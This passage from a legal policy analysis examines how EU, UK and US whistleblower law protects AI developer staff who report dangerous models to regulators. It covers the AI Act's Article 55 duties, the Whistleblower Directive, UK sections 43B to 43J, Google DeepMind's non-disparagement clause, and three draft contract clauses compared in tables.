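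The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on the same day. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model, require a company to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, ask it to withdraw the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Neither the Commerce Department's center nor California's attorney general has comparable powers over a dangerous model whose release breaks no American law.

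The office has started to use these powers, sending its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for companies whose models pose the greatest risks (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Employees could be especially useful here, because a company can be fined for an incorrect or misleading answer, and outsiders may have only its staff to tell them whether an answer is true. However, the office's evaluation unit had only 36 people when enforcement began (Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Wilson Sonsini notes that the office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", so a report may lead to long discussions with the company before an order.

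### What the Whistleblower Directive protects

Suppose LawAI's tester works in Paris under a French contract that forbids any disclosure outside the company and has no exception. The tester wants to tell the AI Office that the company is about to release a model that gives effective help with biological weapons.

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the European Union's Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), to "the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the protection of people who report them. The conditions are in the directive itself.

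The directive covers people who learned of a breach through their work. Article 4 includes former employees, job applicants, self-employed people and anyone working under a contractor or supplier. Coverage doesn't depend on the person's role, so a billing engineer whom California's SB 53 leaves out would qualify in the EU. An employee of a testing firm hired by the developer would also qualify. If the developer ended the firm's contract early in response to that employee's report, that could count as retaliation.

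Under Article 6, the tester needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that it falls within the directive's scope. The directive also covers potential breaches that are "very likely to occur", so a tester can report a planned release before it happens. It also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without breaking its wording, such as running a required safety test in a way that could never find a problem.

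The directive mainly protects external reports to a "competent authority", which it defines as a national body. The AI Office isn't one, but Article 6(4) protects people who report to EU "institutions, bodies, offices or agencies" under the same conditions. The tester doesn't have to tell the company first. The directive's text gives little support for Koivula and Koch's expectation, in a guide written before August 2026, that reporting to a national authority would give the strongest protection. Only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, so a national authority would probably have to pass the report on anyway.

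Under Article 21(2), people who report in accordance with the directive "shall not be considered to have breached any restriction on disclosure of information", provided that they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. The tester's report therefore doesn't breach the confidentiality clause if it meets this condition. Article 21(7) extends the same protection to lawsuits over trade secrets. It is probably necessary to disclose the test results and an email in which managers approve the release despite them, but almost certainly not the model's weights.

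Under Article 24, nobody can waive or limit the directive's rights "by any agreement, policy, form or condition of employment". The flat ban in the tester's contract therefore has no effect on this report.

The directive's rough equivalent of the SEC's Rule 21F-17(a) is Article 23, which requires member states to penalize anyone who hinders or attempts to hinder reporting. But national authorities impose those penalties, not the AI Office, and a company could repeat Commissioner Mersinger's argument that a clause doesn't hinder reporting if nobody enforces it. An unenforced clause may still deter testers who believe it binds them, in France as in the United States.

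If the company dismisses the tester after the report, Article 21(5) presumes that the dismissal was retaliation unless the company proves it had another justified reason. Gitau and colleagues want a similar presumption in US law, but only for the first 90 days, a limit the directive doesn't have.

The EU Whistleblower Directive also protects some people who go public, which neither of California's two statutes expressly does. Under Article 15, people may publish if the authorities took no appropriate action in time, or if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose "an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest". A tester who expects a release within days might meet the second condition, but may publish only what is necessary to reveal the breach.

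### Later amendments and national laws

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows no change to Article 87. The amendments postponed the main rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in sensitive decisions about people, until December 2027 or August 2028. An employee who reports a high-risk system today may therefore find that the duty in question does not apply yet. Wilson Sonsini confirms that the delay does not affect the powers over general-purpose models, so the tester in Paris does not have this problem.

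National law is a bigger source of doubt. A directive sets out what member states' laws must achieve, but an employee generally can't enforce it directly against a private employer, so the tester needs a French statute that meets its requirements. Koivula and Koch report that every member state had adopted a whistleblower law by July 2025. They also cite a 2024 report in which the Commission found that several of these laws needed improvement in the subjects they covered and in their protection from retaliation.

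If a country's whistleblower statute lists the EU laws it covers and its parliament has not added the AI Act, an employer could argue that a report to the AI Office falls outside the statute. The employee could reply that Article 87 applies in every member state without a national law, because the AI Act is a regulation, and that judges must interpret national law consistently with EU law where they can. The employee's argument seems stronger, but anyone who relies on it risks a court disagreeing.

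Early users of the tool may have a weaker claim. If someone reported in January 2026 and lost their job in October, the directive began to cover the AI Act after their report but before their dismissal. Protection under Article 6 depends on whether the information fell within the directive's scope, and an employer would argue that in January it did not. AIWI argues that it did, because the AI Act is a product safety law and the directive already covered product safety.

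### How a catastrophic risk becomes an infringement

The directive protects reports of breaches, as most American statutes do. The tester is better off in Paris mainly because more dangers count as breaches under EU law.

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The definition, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, covers risks that come from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely, with serious effects on, for example, public health, safety or security. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (August 2026) gives examples of these risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, and cyberattacks. Article 55 gives these providers four duties, and staff could have something to report under each.

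| Duty under Article 55 | What an employee might report |
| --- | --- |
| Evaluate the model | Managers cut short the tests for help with biological weapons |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | The company releases a dangerous model with safeguards that staff can easily bypass |
| Track serious incidents and report them without undue delay | The company hides a serious incident from the AI Office |
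| Protect the model and its infrastructure from cyberattack | The model's weights are on a poorly secured server |

In the United States, the tester in LawAI's example may be able to report only conduct that is dangerous but lawful. In the EU, a company that knowingly releases a dangerous model has probably failed to mitigate a systemic risk, so the same facts suggest an infringement. Unlike in California, the tester doesn't have to estimate whether more than 50 people would die.

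But Article 55 doesn't specify how much mitigation is enough, so the tester would have to explain why weak safeguards were inadequate. The tester would have to do the same under the proposed US act, which uses the words "appropriately respond".

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025, makes that explanation easier because its safety and security chapter details how a company can meet its duties under Article 55. In the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories recognize that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art. activeMind.legal's *Article 55* reproduces the rule that companies may rely on such a code to demonstrate compliance.

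Breaking a commitment in the code therefore doesn't automatically infringe the AI Act, but the company loses its easiest way to prove compliance. The code also lets an employee cite a specific commitment instead of arguing about what "mitigate" means. Staff at a company that didn't sign can still rely on Article 55, but they need to know how their employer claims to comply with it.

The code also deals with staff who raise concerns. Measure 8.3 calls for companies to promote a healthy risk culture. One example it gives, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025), is to tell workers every year about the company's whistleblower protection policy and make it easy to find, for instance by publishing it. Another, according to ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*, is to have internal reporting channels that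 people use and to respond properly to reports. A third is not to retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

That last example may be the most useful because it refers to risks rather than breaches. However, it is only an example of a healthy culture, and the code gives employees no right to sue. An employee dismissed in San Francisco could tell the AI Office that a company that had signed the code was ignoring it, but the office could not order the company to rehire them.

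### Dangers that remain outside

The tool accepts some warnings that do not report a breach. A company may have complied with Article 55 if it tested its model thoroughly, used the best available safeguards and accepted a remaining risk, even if a tester thinks that risk is far too high. The tester can still send the warning because it concerns a danger to health. But protection under the directive would depend on whether the tester reasonably believed that the information concerned a breach, or at least conduct that defeated the purpose of the rules.

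It is harder to tell whether the act covers models that companies use only internally. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a company generally places a model on the market if it builds the model into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Purely internal uses are an exception, except for models with systemic risk. A developer that runs its strongest unreleased model in a Paris office may therefore have duties under the act, but one that uses the model only in San Francisco can argue that the model has never reached the EU. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether reports of risks that arise solely from internal use would be protected.

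A company that placed a model on the EU market before August 2, 2025 generally has until August 2, 2027 to comply. The directive leaves member states' rules on classified information in place, so an employee on a secret defense project could not rely on it to disclose classified results.

### A tester in San Francisco with a US contract

Suppose the tester works in San Francisco, under a contract whose whistleblower exception covers reports to any "federal, state or local" agency, as BlueLinx's and Trafigura's corrected clauses did. The company sells the model in the EU, and the tester has good evidence that it infringed Article 55. The AI Office will accept the report.

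The clause does not permit reports to the EU AI Office, and a lawyer who wanted to include foreign authorities would have worded it differently. The EU is not a "federal" government as American contracts use the term. "State" can mean a country in other contexts, but between "federal" and "local" it plainly means a US state such as California or Texas, and the EU is not a country anyway.

The directive probably doesn't help either. AIWI, like Koivula and Koch, says that it protects people whose working relationship is governed by EU law. The text doesn't state this limit explicitly, but the limit follows because the directive works by requiring France and the other member states to change their laws. Article 21(2) would be a good defense in a French court, but the company would sue in San Francisco, and a California judge hearing a dispute about a California job would not normally apply French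 employment law.

The place of work matters more than the law named in the contract. Koivula and Koch note that an employee who works in Paris under a contract that names California law should still be protected, because EU rules bar employers from using a choice of law to remove the mandatory protections of the country where the employee normally works. Section 925 of California's Labor Code similarly protects employees in California.

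American law leaves the San Francisco tester unprotected. Section 1107.1 and the trade secret immunity don't cover reports to foreign authorities. Section 1102.5 might cover a report to an EU agency, but a breach of the AI Act doesn't qualify because the information must disclose a violation of state or federal law, or of a local, state or federal rule, according to the text quoted in Encode's *Whistleblower Protections*.

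The tester has a better argument if the same conduct breaks both European and Californian law. If managers skipped half of a test that the company's published safety framework promised, the company has violated SB 53 and may have violated Article 55. The tester's report to Brussels then also discloses a violation of state law. But the tester would still be relying on an untested reading of section 1102.5, whereas the law would clearly protect a letter to California's attorney general.

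AIWI suggests that US insiders may also get protection through the SEC if the company misled its shareholders, though this requires a separate procedure. This is correct, but a report to the SEC would protect the tester only from retaliation for that report. If the company dismissed the tester for writing to the EU AI Office, it would say that the SEC report had nothing to do with the decision.

Anonymity may be the tester's most practical protection, because a company can't sue or dismiss someone it can't identify. An anonymous report can still breach the contract, though, and if only four people saw the test results, the company may be able to work out who sent them.

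### Two readings of "any governmental agency or entity"

KBR's phrase, "any governmental agency or entity", looks more likely to cover the EU AI Office than "federal, state or local", but no reported decision seems to settle whether such a phrase in a whistleblower exception includes a foreign or EU body.

The broad reading starts from the word "any". The AI Office is part of an institution that makes and enforces law for 27 countries, and "entity" is broad enough to cover it even if the EU is not strictly a government. BlueLinx's lawyers wrote "federal, state or local" when they meant American bodies, so a company that left those words out should have to accept the broader reading. Courts also often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it.

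The narrow reading relies on the examples in KBR's sentence, which are all American federal bodies. A court may read a general phrase in light of the examples beside it. The clause also exists because of an SEC rule, so its drafters were probably not thinking of EU regulators. And the word "any" doesn't always include foreign bodies. In *Small v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court held that "convicted in any court" in a gun law meant American courts only, so a conviction in Japan didn't count. That case interpreted a criminal statute, not a contract, but a company's lawyer would still cite it.

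The broad reading seems slightly better as ordinary English, but even on that reading, KBR's exception lets the tester report only violations of American federal law, which does not include the AI Act. Guggenheim's wording, "law or regulation", removes that obstacle. IDEX's "any government agency" is better still for the tester because it has no subject-matter limit in the SEC's description, although the dispute over foreign bodies remains.

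A developer could end the dispute by adding "in the United States or elsewhere" after "agency" and covering violations of any country's law. The developer might object that staff would then send sensitive security information abroad, and export controls may restrict some technical disclosures even if the contract permits them. A drafter could answer most of that objection by excluding model weights and hazardous instructions from the exception.

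Until a developer does that, the tester's best way to reach the AI Office may be through a colleague, as with the billing engineer in California. If the company has a safety team in Paris or Dublin and the tester shares the results with it in the ordinary course of work, a colleague there who reasonably believes that they reveal a breach can report them to the AI Office with the directive's protection. The tester does not have that protection, and the company might still ask why the tester shared the results with that team.

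## Reports to the UK AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind's contracts

A tester in London cannot use the EU's Whistleblower Directive, because Britain left the EU before member states had to apply it. Britain's whistleblowing law covers dangers that break no law, and it doesn't require the tester to estimate how many people might die. But it favors reports to some recipients much more than others, and the UK AI Security Institute may not be one of the favored recipients. The Institute, a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests advanced models, as the Commerce Department's center does in the United States.

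In autumn 2026, staff at Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, began asking what their contracts let them say about AI risks.

### A lifetime ban on criticizing Google

Sofia Liguori joined DeepMind in 2023 as a research engineer working on routing electricity more efficiently. She resigned on October 20, 2026 over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. Her reasons had little to do with catastrophic risk, as Biddle (2026) points out in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. She first tried to change the company from inside, according to Breese (2026) in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*. She wrote to her team, asked for a discussion that a senior manager refused, and joined more than 600 colleagues in a petition to Google's chief executive.

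Liguori then gave interviews, although her contract had a non-disparagement clause with no end date. She told the BBC that in principle she could not criticize Google for the rest of her life, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). She had always been prepared to be fired, but she told Breese that "being sued by Google is different".

Her colleagues checked their own contracts and found similar clauses. The Washington Post reported the dispute on November 3, after reviewing one contract and interviewing two current employees. Both stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation (International Business Times, *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses*, 2026). Dozens of staff had discussed the clause internally, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984* (Wilkins, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, 2026).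 Nobody has disclosed how many people the clause binds.

In response, a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticize it after leaving. Google also removed the part that extended the ban beyond the end of the job from contracts for new hires. A spokesperson told the Post, "We've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility," as quoted in The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. The company also pointed to its internal channels for safety concerns. Google did not change existing contracts, and staff want it to amend those too.

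Wilkins, The A.V. Club and Radar Digital all describe the clause without quoting it, and none of them mentions an exception for whistleblowers. The clause may well have one, since British contracts often state that nothing in them prevents a "protected disclosure", the statutory name for a report that whistleblowing law protects. An engineer who found that sentence would still have to learn which reports qualify.

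The A.V. Club also calls the clause an NDA and writes that it stops staff from sharing what they know about AI's dangers. A ban on criticism does this in part, but DeepMind's staff presumably also have an ordinary confidentiality clause. Neither the executive's statement nor the new contracts, as these outlets describe them, would change that clause. An engineer could therefore be allowed to call a model dangerous but still be barred from showing anyone the test results.

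### Dangers that qualify without a violation

The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 added its rules to the Employment Rights Act 1996. Section 43B of the 1996 act lists the subjects that a protected disclosure may concern, including crimes, failures to comply with a legal obligation, damage to the environment, danger to "the health or safety of any individual", and deliberate concealment of any of these.

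Suppose LawAI's tester, with the same evidence about biological weapons, works at a developer's London office. Under section 43B, danger to health or safety qualifies even though the release breaks no law. The section sets no minimum number of deaths and has no list of dangerous capabilities. It also doesn't require the tester to belong to a safety team, so the billing engineer whom California's SB 53 leaves out could make the same report.

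Section 43B covers breaches of any country's law, wherever they happen. A London employee could report that the company has infringed Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, or ignored the safety framework it published under SB 53. KBR's exception is far narrower because it is limited to "federal law or regulation".

To be protected, the tester must disclose information, not just an opinion, and must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show the danger. An honest and reasonable mistake doesn't remove the protection. A table of test scores with a sentence on what the model helped with should be enough, but "This model worries me" is probably too vague.

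The word "likely" could cause more trouble. Section 43B covers reports that a person's safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". In *Kraus v Penna* (2004), a case about a predicted breach of a legal obligation, the Employment Appeal Tribunal took "likely" to mean at least probable. A company could argue that a 5 percent chance of a mass killing isn't probable. The tester would answer that the section requires only that people are likely to be in danger, not that they are likely to die. An unlocked store of explosives endangers the neighbors even if a thief will probably never find it. That answer seems right, but no reported decision appears to apply it to an AI model.

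A disclosure doesn't qualify for whistleblowing protection if making it is a crime, which it may be when the material is classified. Google signed a classified AI agreement with the Pentagon in April 2026, so some DeepMind staff may have information that whistleblowing law wouldn't protect them for disclosing outside the company.

### Six kinds of recipient

A qualifying subject is only half of the test. Sections 43C to 43H set conditions that depend on who receives the report.

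| Section | Recipient | What else the worker needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 43C | The employer, or someone else responsible for the problem | Nothing |
| 43D | A lawyer | To be seeking legal advice |
| 43E | A government minister | An employer whose members or head ministers appoint under a statute |
| 43F | A prescribed person | A reasonable belief that the matter is within that person's remit and that the information is substantially true |
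| 43G | Anyone else | The same belief about truth, no motive of personal gain, one of three further conditions, and a report that is reasonable overall |
| 43H | Anyone else, if the problem is exceptionally serious | The same belief about truth, no motive of personal gain, and a report that is reasonable overall |

Section 43E does not cover a Google tester's report to the Institute, even though the Institute is part of a government department. The section applies only to people who work for certain public bodies, and Google is not one.

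Prescribed persons are organizations and individuals that the government has designated by order to receive reports on particular subjects. There are more than 60, mostly regulators. The Institute is not a regulator, and it did not exist when the government made the main order in 2014.

That order has changed several times. The update history of *Whistleblowing* (2023), the government's regularly updated list, records new prescribed persons and altered remits from June 2, 2026, but does not name them. A tester should therefore check the current list for both the Institute and its parent department before writing to the Institute. The tester should also check the remits, because if the list includes the department only for some other subject, a warning about biological weapons is not covered.

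If the list covers reports to the Institute about AI risk, the tester needs only a reasonable belief that the information is substantially true. If it doesn't, the report has to meet the conditions of section 43G or 43H. The Secretary of State could amend the list by order to settle the question, without a new act of Parliament.

### What a report to an unlisted Institute must satisfy

Under section 43G, the tester must meet one of these conditions:

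- the tester reasonably believes that the employer will retaliate for a report made internally or to a prescribed person
- no prescribed person covers the matter, and the tester reasonably believes that the employer would probably hide or destroy the evidence
- the tester has already given substantially the same information to the employer or a prescribed person

A safety tester may have met the last condition just by doing the job. Someone who finds that a model can help with a biological weapon normally sends the results to a manager, and section 43G requires only an earlier disclosure of substantially the same information. Putting the concern in writing as well would make it harder for anyone to dismiss the earlier report as routine test data.

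A tribunal would then decide whether going to the Institute was reasonable. It would consider how serious the danger was, whether it was continuing or still to come, who received the report, and what the employer had done or might reasonably have been expected to do about the earlier warning. It would also consider any confidentiality the employer owes to others, so it would be better to leave customers' data out of the report.

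The Institute is about the most defensible recipient a tester could choose, because it is part of the government, its staff understand the evidence, and telling them is not publication. The timing is harder to defend. If the tester warns a manager on Monday about a Friday release and writes to the Institute on Tuesday, the company will say it had no chance to respond. The tester can reply that waiting until after the release would have made the report useless.

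Section 43H avoids that argument, because the tester does not have to go to anyone else first. But the act doesn't define "exceptionally serious", and tribunals decide case by case. The tester must reasonably believe that the information is true, but the problem must actually be exceptionally serious, so the tester's own view of its seriousness isn't decisive. Strong evidence that a model can help with a weapon that could kill thousands ought to qualify, but a disputed result that the company's scientists attribute to a faulty test might not.

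Both routes require more than an internal report does, because the tester must reasonably believe that the information "and any allegation contained in it" are substantially true. A letter that gives the scores and the release date is therefore safer than one that also accuses managers of suppressing the results to please investors.

A tester who finds this too uncertain could write to an existing prescribed person instead. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, and the local councils that enforce safety law in most offices have long been on the list. Their remits cover dangers to the public from people's work. Any member of the House of Commons can also receive reports on subjects within other prescribed persons' remits. A tester's warning about a biological weapon may therefore have clearer protection if it goes to a local council than to the Institute's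 specialists.

The company would object that a stranger's misuse of a released model has too little to do with work in a London office. The tester needs only a reasonable belief that the matter is within the remit, but a tribunal might not find that belief reasonable. A sympathetic member of Parliament is probably the better choice, since an MP can ask the Institute to examine the evidence and a council is unlikely to know whom to contact.

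### What section 43J does to the contract

Section 43J makes a term in any agreement between a worker and an employer, including a settlement agreement, "void in so far as it purports to preclude" a protected disclosure. If the tester's report to the Institute satisfies section 43G or 43H, neither a confidentiality clause nor a lifetime ban on criticism can bar it, even if the contract contains no exception. A clause choosing California law doesn't change this, because the act applies to work in Britain whatever law governs the employment.

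But the words "in so far as" mean that the clause loses its effect only on protected disclosures and keeps whatever force it otherwise has on everything else. Radar Digital makes the more general point that British law protects some reports, even after a person has left, but not all public criticism.

Section 43J probably doesn't protect Liguori's statement in Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026) that she was "so disgusted by Google", because it is an opinion and discloses no information. She also said that Google had received warnings, internally and from a consultancy, that its cloud contract with Israel could facilitate human rights violations. That is information, and it might tend to show a breach of some country's law. But because she gave it to the media, she would still have to satisfy section 43G or 43H. A court is unlikely ever to decide whether her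 statements are protected, because Google has said it won't enforce the clause.

The staff who told the Post that the clause may be unenforceable were therefore partly right. The clause is void to the extent that it bars protected disclosures. It may still be valid against ordinary insults, though Google would have to prove a financial loss to recover much in damages.

Section 43J also leaves out some people whom AI developers depend on, because it covers only agreements between workers and their employers. If DeepMind hires an outside firm to test a model, the section does not apply to the contract between the two companies. The firm's employees are protected against their own employer, but an agreement that one of them signs directly with DeepMind would probably fall outside the section unless DeepMind largely set the terms of that person's work.

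As in the United States, separate provisions cover retaliation. Other sections of the 1996 act make it unlawful to punish a worker for a protected disclosure, and automatically unfair to dismiss an employee mainly for making one. Compensation has no upper limit. The tester in San Francisco can't rely on the act, because it generally protects people who work in Britain. A US employee who writes to the Institute is in much the same position as one who writes to Brussels.

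Britain has no general equivalent of Rule 21F-17(a). No agency reviews AI developers' contracts and fines them for wording that deters reports, so a company can keep a void clause in its template for years without penalty. Other regulators provide partial substitutes. The Solicitors Regulation Authority has warned solicitors in England and Wales not to use NDAs to deter protected disclosures, and the Financial Conduct Authority requires banks and insurers to include an express whistleblowing exception in settlement agreements. The FCA's rule achieves something similar to the SEC's enforcement cases, but it doesn't apply to a company like DeepMind.

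### Relying on a promise not to enforce

Employees who want to criticize Google after leaving still have the old clause in their contracts, although an executive has said the company won't use it. Staff told the Post that such assurances leave them uncertain, and English contract law gives some grounds for that uncertainty.

Under the doctrine of promissory estoppel, a promise not to use a contractual right can bind a company even if the other side gave nothing in return. The promise must be clear, the person must have relied on it, and it must be unfair for the company to break it. An engineer who left in October, heard the statement in early November and then gave an interview would have a good defense if Google sued.

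Liguori is in a weaker position on this point because she gave her first interviews before the executive made the promise, so she cannot have relied on it when she gave them. In practice, Google would look absurd if it sued her now, which may protect her better than the doctrine does.

Estoppel also gives weaker protection to people who leave later, because a company can usually withdraw such a promise for the future by giving reasonable notice. If new management withdrew it in 2028, an engineer who resigned in 2029 would again be bound by the original text. Many contracts also provide that only a signed document can change them, and the UK Supreme Court upheld such a term in *Rock Advertising v MWB* (2018). An executive's statement at a staff meeting would not amend a contract with that term, though estoppel might still help someone who had relied on the statement.

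As Breese reports it, the promise covers only people who criticize the company after leaving. It does not protect a current employee who speaks publicly about a dangerous model, or a former employee who discloses confidential test results. The new contracts appear to have the same limits, since Google removed only the part of the ban that continued after employment.

An amended contract is better than a company's assurance, largely regardless of how a judge would rule, because the employee can read it, show it to a lawyer and keep a copy, and it doesn't depend on who runs the company. OpenAI came closer to this in May 2024, when it released many former employees from their non-disparagement terms instead of only saying that it wouldn't use them. The SEC took a similar view when it penalized D. E. Shaw over an unamended employment agreement, even though the firm had sent staff a reassuring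 email.

That precedent could apply to Google. Its parent company, Alphabet, has shares listed in the United States, and a lifetime ban on criticism with no exception for the SEC would resemble the clause in the 2024 complaint against OpenAI. It is uncertain whether Rule 21F-17(a) covers a contract that a London employee signed for work there.

A promise reaches everyone at once without anyone having to sign anything, but Google could achieve the same with one formal deed releasing all current and former staff. It would give up little by doing so, because confidentiality clauses already protect its secrets and defamation law deals with damaging falsehoods. The lifetime clause mainly adds power over opinions and true statements.

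One employee told the Post that if the clause isn't enforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people." That may be an unfair account of why the clause was first included, since companies often reuse templates without rereading them, but it is a fairer explanation for keeping a clause after staff have asked the company to remove it. Liguori told Ette Media that people should distinguish "our perception of the boundaries" from the real ones, but most employees have no safe way to find out where the real boundaries are.

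New legislation may not settle the matter. In late November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he was bringing forward changes to let victims of crime or workplace harassment speak freely despite an NDA, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Wynn-Williams on UK NDA Ban* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report. A tester who finds a dangerous capability is normally a victim of neither. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive who wrote a memoir critical of the company, asked Burnham to protect AI insiders too and to make the changes retrospective. Retrospective protection matters most to DeepMind's staff, because they have already signed the contracts containing the disputed terms.

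Google could do more for safety reports by naming the AI Security Institute in its whistleblowing policy than by deleting the lifetime ban. Under section 43C, a worker who follows an employer-authorized procedure for reporting to someone outside the company counts as having reported to the employer. Any developer that named the Institute would therefore move reports to it from the category where protection is hardest to get to the one where it is easiest. The tester would need only a reasonable belief that the information tends to show a danger and that disclosing it is in the public interest, whether or not the government adds the Institute to its list.

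## Three clauses tested against the same reports

A safety evaluator in San Francisco tests models for a large frontier developer. California law governs the evaluator's contract, and the job makes the evaluator a covered employee under SB 53. At different times, the evaluator finds evidence of three problems:

- The company told investors that every model completes a set list of safety tests, but it skipped some of them.
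- The company's published safety framework promised a full biological-weapons test before each release, and managers cut the test short.
- A new model gives effective help with a biological weapon. The company plans to release it only in the United States, has told no lies about it and is breaking no law.

For each problem, the evaluator considers writing to the SEC, the Commerce Department's center for testing AI models (CAISSI, formerly CAISI), California's attorney general, the EU AI Office or the UK AI Security Institute, making fifteen possible letters in all.

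### Wording that AI developers have published

The best test would use the clauses that AI developers' staff sign, but few of those are public. Securities rules require listed companies to file executives' pay contracts, but generally not the forms that ordinary employees sign. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 before listing its shares, came with 33 exhibits. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists contracts on severance, equity, office leases and chips among them, but no employee confidentiality agreement.

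Anthropic has published part of its whistleblowing rules. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes a policy for reporting suspected breaches of the company's safety framework. Reports go to the officer responsible for the framework, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. The evaluator could report the shortened test through such a channel, but the channel is internal. AIWI found that four of six major developers, including Meta and Google DeepMind, had published no whistleblowing policy or only fragments of one.

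Google's parent company, Alphabet (2026), filed a stock agreement under which someone dismissed for "Cause" loses all unvested shares. "Cause" includes a material breach of the person's confidentiality agreement, and the definition has no exception for reports to the authorities. The agreement gives the person 30 days to remedy the breach, but they can't take back a letter that a regulator has already read. The evaluator would not sign this agreement because it is for someone who reports directly to the board. Equity agreements for other staff could work the same way, however.

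Under Google's code of conduct, staff who believe that "a violation of law has occurred" can always raise it with a government agency. Read literally, "has occurred" excludes a violation that is planned but hasn't happened yet. Apple, which also trains AI models, has published an agreement that lets people on work assignments contact government agencies about "unlawful or inappropriate acts". An evaluator could plausibly call the release of a dangerous model inappropriate even if it is lawful. But the permission covers only federal, state and local agencies in the United States.

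Meta's Code of Conduct (2026) has the wording closest to KBR's. It is not intended to restrict employees from contacting, or giving documents to, "a government agency regarding a possible legal violation", even if they don't tell Meta. Unlike KBR's passage, the wording isn't limited to federal law.

However, the exception protects fewer people than the Code binds. The Code applies to "Meta Personnel", which includes contractors and workers supplied by other firms, but the exception mentions only "employees". The exception also limits only the Code and company policies, not the separate confidentiality agreement to which the Code refers staff. If that agreement has no exception of its own, Meta has the same problem as D. E. Shaw, whose good policies did not make up for a restrictive contract.

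The agreements people sign when they leave Meta are already in dispute. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former executive who wrote a memoir critical of the company, alleged that her severance agreement unlawfully restricted her from claiming an SEC award and that Meta was seeking $50,000 for each disparaging statement. Grassley (2025) wrote to Meta about these allegations.

### The three clauses

Clause A adapts Meta's wording and puts it where it would do the most good, in the confidentiality agreement itself:

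> This agreement does not restrict employees from contacting a government agency, or giving it documents, about a possible legal violation, even if they do not tell the Company.

Clause B is invented. It combines general savings wording with a prior-notice requirement:

> Employee may disclose Confidential Information as permitted by law, after notice to the Legal Department.

Companies have used harsher terms than this. Regulatory and Compliance quotes a separation agreement from a case the SEC settled. The agreement required an employee who was asked or obliged to disclose information to notify the company "within one business day" and to let it take whatever steps it thought appropriate to prevent or limit the disclosure.

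Clause C is a draft written for AI safety:

> Nothing in this or any other agreement or policy of the Company stops current or former employees, contractors or outside testers from reporting to a listed authority, or to their own lawyer, what they reasonably believe may be a violation of any law or a serious danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the danger breaks no law. They may report without being asked and without telling the Company before or afterwards. They may include documents and keep any award. The Company will not ask whether they have reported. It will not sue, dismiss or penalize them, or withhold pay or equity, for reporting. The listed authorities are all federal, state and local public bodies in the United States, including the SEC, the Department of Commerce and legislatures; the EU AI Office; the UK AI Security Institute; and any body that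 takes over their work. Model weights, and instructions that would help someone cause the harm, may be sent only through a secure channel that the authority provides. This limit does not apply to reports protected by the whistleblower rules of the SEC or the CFTC.

### What the words permit and what the law protects

The first table shows which letters each clause permits.

| Clause and report | SEC | Commerce center | California attorney general | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute |
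| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, investors misled | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| A, framework broken | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| A, lawful danger | No | No | No | No | No |
| B, any of the three | Yes, after notice | Yes, after notice | Yes, after notice | Unclear | Unclear |
| C, any of the three | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Clause B permits whatever the law permits, so filling in its row requires researching the law first. Its cells are marked "unclear" where no statute clearly protects the letter, because "as permitted by law" could mean either that no law forbids the letter or that some law protects it.

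Clause B allows more reports about dangers that break no law than Clause A does. SB 53 protects the evaluator's warning to a federal authority or the attorney general, so the law permits it on either reading. But the evaluator has to know about SB 53 and tell the company's lawyers before sending the letter.

The second table leaves out the contract's terms. "Yes" means that the law forbids the developer from punishing the evaluator for the letter or using a contract to prevent the letter.

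| Report | SEC | Commerce center | California attorney general | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investors misled | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Framework broken | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Lawful danger | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

### Five of the letters

The letter to the SEC about misled investors is the safest of the fifteen. The SEC reads Rule 21F-17(a) as prohibiting notice requirements like Clause B's, so the evaluator can ignore that requirement. The SEC could penalize the company for the clause even if the evaluator never sent the letter. None of the other four authorities has a comparable record of policing contracts. But an evaluator who believes the requirement is binding will still give notice, and the company will know who is reporting.

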